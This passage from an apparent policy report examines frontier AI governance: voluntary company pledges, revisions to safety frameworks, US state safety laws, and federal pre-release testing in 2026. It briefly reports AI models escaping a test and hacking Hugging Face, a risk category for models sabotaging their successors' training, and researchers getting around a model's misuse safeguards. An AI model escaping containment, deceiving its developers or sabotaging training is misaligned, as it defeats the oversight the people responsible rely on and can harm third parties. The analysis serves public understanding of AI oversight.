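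The study's main limitation is that it measures public disclosure, not private conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its models, so the 17% could be much too low. The low score for rewards is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

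Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signers scored well because their practices already suited the promises. The FTC's surveys of website privacy policies had similar limits, but FTC staff did the counting, and nobody in government did a similar count for these pledges.

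### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of pledges. Their *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American companies, including xAI, and seven others: Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

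Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

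OpenAI's framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI says it won't release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too.

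This is much more specific than a promise to "invest". But each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the Seoul text, companies should take advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". They can withhold sensitive commercial information, and they can change their approach later if they publish their reasons. Yoshua Bengio, who later helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, welcomed the pledges but said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

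### Who met the Seoul promises

Four more companies signed after the summit, making twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what they have published. At the end of 2025, twelve had a safety framework and six had none, including Zhipu and Mistral AI. Mistral is based in France, which hosted the summit that was the deadline for publishing a framework. Of the other two companies, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework that covered only AI that runs on its devices.

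Some of the published frameworks lacked elements the companies had promised. METR looked for the main elements in the twelve documents. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six of the original sixteen signers had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR counted what the companies wrote, so its figures do not show whether any of them would actually stop.

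The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, had been more critical a week after the deadline. It found that most of the original signers, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. xAI had published only a draft by then and did not finish its framework until August 2025.

Companies have also been late with safety reports on individual models. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety report in August. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. Companies had promised in Seoul to report their models' capabilities and limits, but the text set no deadline, which makes it hard to say who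 was right.

By mid-2026 the leading companies had published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, which suggests that law was producing some changes that the pledges had not. The index still found that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

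### Companies rewrite their frameworks

A company can rewrite the safety framework it has to follow. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, covered the risk that a model could be dangerously persuasive. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped that category and said it would handle the problem through its other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework.

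OpenAI's 2025 revision also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a clause protects a careful company from falling behind a careless one, but it also means a company can weaken its own rules because a competitor failed to take precautions.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the best-documented history. Anthropic published it in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

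Anthropic keeps a public log of revisions to its policy, which was on its ninth version by July 2026. Some of the early changes relaxed a requirement that the company had just failed to meet or would soon face. In the policy's first year, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late, then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders that those safeguards had to stop. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed all this itself, as outsiders would have had trouble discovering that the tests were late.

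The biggest revision, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. The table draws mainly on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic implied that it would pause development and release | No such promise |
| Security against theft by foreign governments | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
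| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic must argue that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, and no duty to make that argument |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| A model that sabotages the training of its successors | No separate category | Covered |
| Overall level of risk | No regular report | A public report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |
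| Plans for future safeguards | Higher levels, mostly undefined | A published "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |

Existing safeguards stayed in place, but the timing of the change on automated research was awkward. On 10 February Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the old threshold, but that this was becoming harder to say with confidence. Two weeks later the company replaced the threshold with a higher one.

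Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite, including that it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies might have helped, but they ran into the pacing problem, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

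Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, and that less careful developers might take the lead if it stopped while its rivals carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so burdensome.

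Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that it was better to say so than to keep a promise it would not honour. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which in 2023 applied only in an extreme emergency. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

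A commenter on Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, remembered the promise differently, writing that Anthropic employees had never described it as depending on what other companies did. If Williams and Freund are right about the footnote, the promise was always weaker than many people believed, and Anthropic benefited from the misunderstanding for more than two years. Anthropic had also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Under the Seoul text, companies could change their approach to meeting the commitments if they explained why, and Anthropic did explain. It is doubtful that a changed "approach" can include dropping the promise to stop, but no one has the authority to decide.

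The new reports and roadmap have had some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to ask for outside review of the risk reports.

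On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had removed its promise to pause nine months earlier. Companies can evidently restrain themselves without a written commitment, but customers, rivals and governments can't rely on restraint that a company can end whenever it chooses.

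### What pledges can and cannot do

The most obvious argument for pledges is speed. The White House obtained its commitments four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, whereas the European Commission could not penalise the developer of a model like the one behind ChatGPT until 44 months after ChatGPT appeared. But this compares the date of a promise with the date of enforcement, and almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, the average signer could show that it had done about half of what it promised.

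The pledges also gave companies and their critics a common vocabulary. METR found that the frameworks most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI defined a biological threshold partly by how much a model would help someone with a basic scientific education. Outsiders can compare such definitions and notice when a company changes one.

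The best argument for the pledges is that they gave legislators something to copy. California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to write safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation uses the companies' documents as a point of reference. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did much the same in 1977, when it turned the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA into an ordinance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written frameworks before the Seoul summit, so companies might have written them without it, but the summit set a deadline and brought in companies that had not.

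Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the White House or Seoul commitments. In principle the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deception, as it does with privacy policies, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "prioritise" research. The six companies that had published no framework by the end of 2025 faced bad publicity at most, and bad publicity had little effect when the best-known companies changed their promises. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic still came first in that July's safety ranking, five months after it changed its own. Anthropic may well have deserved first place, but a company can apparently weaken a central promise and still rank ahead of its rivals.

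The prospect of a law matters here too, which fits the economists' model of regulatory threat. In 2023 the White House told the companies that it would seek legislation. By 2026 Anthropic was citing an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for promising less. Its explanation differs slightly from the economists'. Anthropic said that without a law to bind its competitors, it could not realistically go much further than they did.

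Williams and Freund pointed out that, by this logic, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still argues that good practice spreads as companies compete for staff and customers. But he also calls for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast the most advanced AI develops.

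## State laws that turned company practice into duties

In 2024 California's legislature tried to require much more of AI companies than they had promised. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047 that February. The state Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9 in August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

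### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, a developer would have needed defences against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

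An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt.

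The shutdown rule was among the most disputed parts of the bill. Developers cannot switch off copies of an open model on other people's computers, so the final text covered only models that developers directly control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Google and Meta also objected. OpenAI, which had called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, now said regulation should come from Congress. After amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

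In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill judged danger by a model's size and cost. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, and said any rules must keep pace with the technology.

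Dickinson and Frazier make the same fair criticism of computing thresholds, but SB 53, which Newsom signed, was more acceptable than SB 1047 mainly because it required less. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is even less likely to catch a small but dangerous model. It is also harder to update, because the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas SB 1047's board could have changed which models were covered by issuing regulations.

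### The three laws compared

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of academics, whose June 2025 report stressed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. SB 53 adopted the first two. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York column below is based on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

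| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | As California | As California |
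| What they publish | Safety records, with redactions | Safety framework; risk summary for each new model | As California | As California, plus the audit report, with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | No | Every year |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

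Under all three laws in force or on the way, the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, an outside research group, estimated in May 2026 that only three models exceeded it and about fifteen more exceeded only the EU's.

### What the laws copy and what they add

California's legislators openly based SB 53 on what companies already did. The bill's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Much of what a framework must cover, including risk thresholds and safeguards, was already in the Seoul commitments. A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model with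 the system card it would probably have published anyway.

SB 53 also creates duties that the pledges lacked. A large developer must:

- obey its own framework, or face a fine;
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
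- send that office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- let employees who work on these risks warn the authorities without retaliation.

The first of these duties requires companies to make a promise, which California can then enforce. In 2000, the FTC could only enforce the privacy promises that websites chose to make. But the company still writes the promise, and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law forbids such a change. The threat of a fine even gives a company a reason to promise less. The fine is also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

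Illinois's annual audit requirement goes furthest beyond company practice. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid note-taking or copying. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report and sends the same version to the state.

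The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as steamboat owners chose and paid their inspectors under the weak act of 1838. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, which is different from checking whether its models are safe. Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns that accountants may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give such a profession time to develop. Legislators later removed the audit requirement.

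### SB 53's first year

The first serious incident after SB 53 took effect came when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The law did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener called the omission a mistake. Losing control of a model is reportable under the law only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer can also be reportable, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke deception.

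The Assembly committee's analysis suggests that the gap came from one of the changes made "to address opposition concerns", which limited some types of incident to those that actually cause harm. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not the harm followed.

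Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. That month the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

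In September, the Midas Project separately accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that, if the accusation is true, OpenAI may have broken SB 53. No court has ruled on the claim.

In November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). California had laws against deceptive business claims and public nuisances long before SB 53. The state does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 itself. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are confidential and the first anonymised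 summary is not due until January 2027.

### Learning from companies, or letting them set the limit

CSIS found that, among six state bills, modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed.

One reading is that self-regulation did what its supporters hoped. Companies worked out how to test for dangerous capabilities and record the results, and legislators then required the same of companies that would not have done so on their own. Copying company practice also helps legislators avoid requiring things that companies cannot do. China's regulator included such requirements in its first draft rules on generative AI. California's Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none.

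The other reading is that companies limited how much the law could require. Besides dropping audits, California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the requirement to publicly disclose risks from internal use. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025). New York stripped the RAISE Act of outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a ban on releasing high-risk models. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with later bills moving towards it once California had settled on a version the industry could accept.

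The industry was divided over SB 53, however. Anthropic supported the bill and had published a proposal for legislators to use, while several trade groups opposed it or demanded changes. CSIS's pattern also rests on very few cases, since two of the six bills are still pending. In two states, legislatures did pass stronger bills, and the governor was the obstacle. California's legislature passed SB 1047, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the ban on dangerous releases still in it.

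The evidence fits both readings, because most of the laws' text came from company practice and company opposition helped decide what was removed. States can still go further, as Illinois did when it required audits that California and New York had rejected, though it gave companies until 2028 to prepare.

### From first bill to first duty

| Law | First bill | First duty | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
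| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| SB 315 | February 2026 | January 2027 | 11 |
| SB 315, audits only | February 2026 | January 2028 | 23 |

The Illinois dates start on 3 February 2026, when the General Assembly received a bill of the same name. SB 315 is officially a year older, but the Senate replaced its whole text in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Counting from an unsuccessful 2025 Illinois bill on frontier models would add about a year.

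Every figure is well below the 39 months that the EU's AI Act took to enter into force. The state laws are much narrower, and borrowing from the companies' frameworks probably saved time. But legislators did not need a long period of self-regulation to learn from. Wiener introduced SB 1047 only five months after Anthropic published the first such framework. Newsom's veto of that bill accounts for about twelve of California's 23 months, since the bill would normally have taken effect in January 2025 if he had signed it.

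### Washington against the states

While the states were legislating, Republicans in Washington tried to preempt them with federal law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for light national rules that would override state laws. Snow reports that a White House letter effectively killed a Utah bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans. Its Republican sponsor plans to reintroduce it, and other Republican state legislators asked the White House to let states act.

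The most developed compromise is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would impose duties much like those in the state laws and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Congress has not passed it, and the three state laws still stand.

The best argument for preemption is that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. A developer can satisfy all three reporting deadlines by meeting the 72-hour one. The argument would be stronger if other states passed substantially different laws. Michigan's pending bill, for instance, could cover models that cost as little as $5 million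 to train.

None of this supports the claim that law is too slow for AI, because if it were, nobody would need to forbid states to legislate. When Pritzker signed SB 315, the Daily Herald reported that he blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians "captive to special interests". His explanation is partisan, and members of Congress also disagree sincerely about what a national law should contain, but the White House deliberately chose to delay when it intervened in Utah.

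The state laws already leave room for a federal one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and Illinois can accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of their own, though Illinois also requires equivalent audits. Both states leave less room for city rules. California's law overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, cannot regulate that risk the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research in 1977.

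## Government testing of AI models by agreement, June to August 2026

While the White House was pressing states not to regulate AI, federal officials began controlling the release of new models. In June 2026 they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model to about 20 companies. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The officials relied on an executive order that asked developers to cooperate and, in Anthropic's case, on export controls.

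### From compulsory reports to voluntary testing

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had made some cooperation compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful (Federal Register, 2023).

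Developers did not need permission to release anything, but Republicans and the industry still saw the use of a defence law as overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The order had lasted less than fifteen months when Trump revoked it on the first day of his new term, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and limited its release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says the government was unprepared. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the federal agency that helps defend power grids and hospitals against hackers still had no access to the model.

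By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft order gave officials up to 90 days to review a model before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said he worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June cut the review period to 30 days (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*).

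The table compares the two presidents' orders, using the text of Trump's in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Trained with over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences | Advanced cyber capabilities, above a classified threshold |
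| Main dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Regular reports, including test results | Use of the model for up to 30 days |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's order is weaker because a developer can decline, but access to a model is more useful than a report. A report covers only the tests the company chose to run, whereas officials who have the model can run their own. The 30 days also come earlier than most news reports suggested, before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may get it ahead of the public. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order has no criteria for choosing these partners.

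### Export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, on a Friday evening, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

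Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report had reached the government. Anthropic replied that other companies' models and its own weaker ones could produce the same results. It argued that such a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, so the public record is largely Anthropic's side of the dispute.

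The legal basis for the directive was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

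Export law was a poor fit for the problem because the worry was misuse of the model, but the order restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to identify its users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access.

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also made four commitments:

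- to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards;
- to tell them quickly about serious weaknesses;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic said that some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described the conditions set by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as requirements for bringing the model back online. Lutnick explained that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers could learn little from this explanation about how to avoid the same treatment.

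A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed scale for the severity of such weaknesses might have prevented it. Biden's order had told government scientists to write guidelines for red-teaming, which could have led to such a scale. The reporting duty alone would probably have made little difference. Officials already had information about the model, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, but they had no standard for deciding when a weakness was serious enough to act on.

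### OpenAI's negotiated release

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, after the company had been discussing the model with officials for about a month. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

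On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the arrangement more gently, writing that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

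The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. When reporters wrote that the government had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

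### How voluntary the arrangement was

The official was right about Trump's order. Under one clause, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. But another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department had just used one of those powers to take Anthropic's best models off the market. So a developer that needed no permission to release a model could still lose the right to offer it to foreigners three days later.

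OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic received its order. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and refusing would have broken no law, but it had good reason to wonder what would follow if it refused. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In June the White House publicly urged Meta to sign up for reviews, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

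This threat was far more credible than the prospect of a bill in Congress, and it got officials access to models that the 2023 pledges had not entitled them to. Nuclear utilities also listened to INPO partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. But a utility knew which agency held that power and what its licence required, whereas AI developers dealt with several White House offices, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, under a classified threshold.

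Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach, Semafor reported. "Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic, but it fits OpenAI less well because OpenAI could have refused. No developer appears to have tested what would happen if it refused outright, though.

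### A testing centre with $15 million

CAISI, which did the testing, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its funding is small for the work the administration has given it:

| Annual funding | $ million |
|---|---|
| Available in 2026 | 15 |
| White House request for 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | 26 |
| IFP's estimate for everything in Trump's 2025 AI plan | 84 |

A third of the 2026 money comes from a temporary loan. The White House prepared its 2027 request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the request does not reflect the alarm that followed. IFP was campaigning for a bigger budget, and its $84 million figure covers jobs other than testing, such as representing the United States in international standards bodies. But its figures for developing and running tests, setting standards and monitoring the field come to $38.3 million before computing and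 support costs, about two and a half times what the centre has. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the Great American AI Act, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

A poorly funded tester must rely on the companies it tests. OpenAI supplied experts during the review of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised both staff and computing power. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, because developers know their models best. But a centre that cannot afford to repeat or extend a company's tests will find it hard to disagree with that company. Officials without good evidence may either miss a danger or overreact to a minor one.

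### The framework that the White House kept private

Trump's order gave officials 60 days to design a regular process for reviewing models, and the White House said they had met the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials did not plan to publish the framework, although the order classified only the tests and the threshold. An official said the lack of classification did not oblige the government to "broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

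Outsiders know about the testing framework only through people who spoke to reporters. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a framework for closed models, whose developers do not release the files. A model qualifies if it has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either term. Officials would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Several offices would help review it.

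Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at this stage makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves little time to fix problems and may come too late to prevent harm during development. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose releases are the hardest to undo. The US government could hardly have expected Chinese developers to volunteer, but it could have invited American ones.

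Some developers of open models might welcome avoiding a month of review. Others told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but most had no way of learning what the government wanted. Without seeing the terms, they could not easily volunteer.

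Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, complained of an "unpredictable approach". They asked what standards officials used to judge a model dangerous, which agencies decided, what law allowed the export controls and how a company could challenge a decision. They also warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without notice. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the lower price of Chinese models mattered more, though he agreed that unpredictability made the problem worse (Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

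*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to release the framework. The White House had still not released it as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Less than three weeks later, the companies signed their public accord with Trump.

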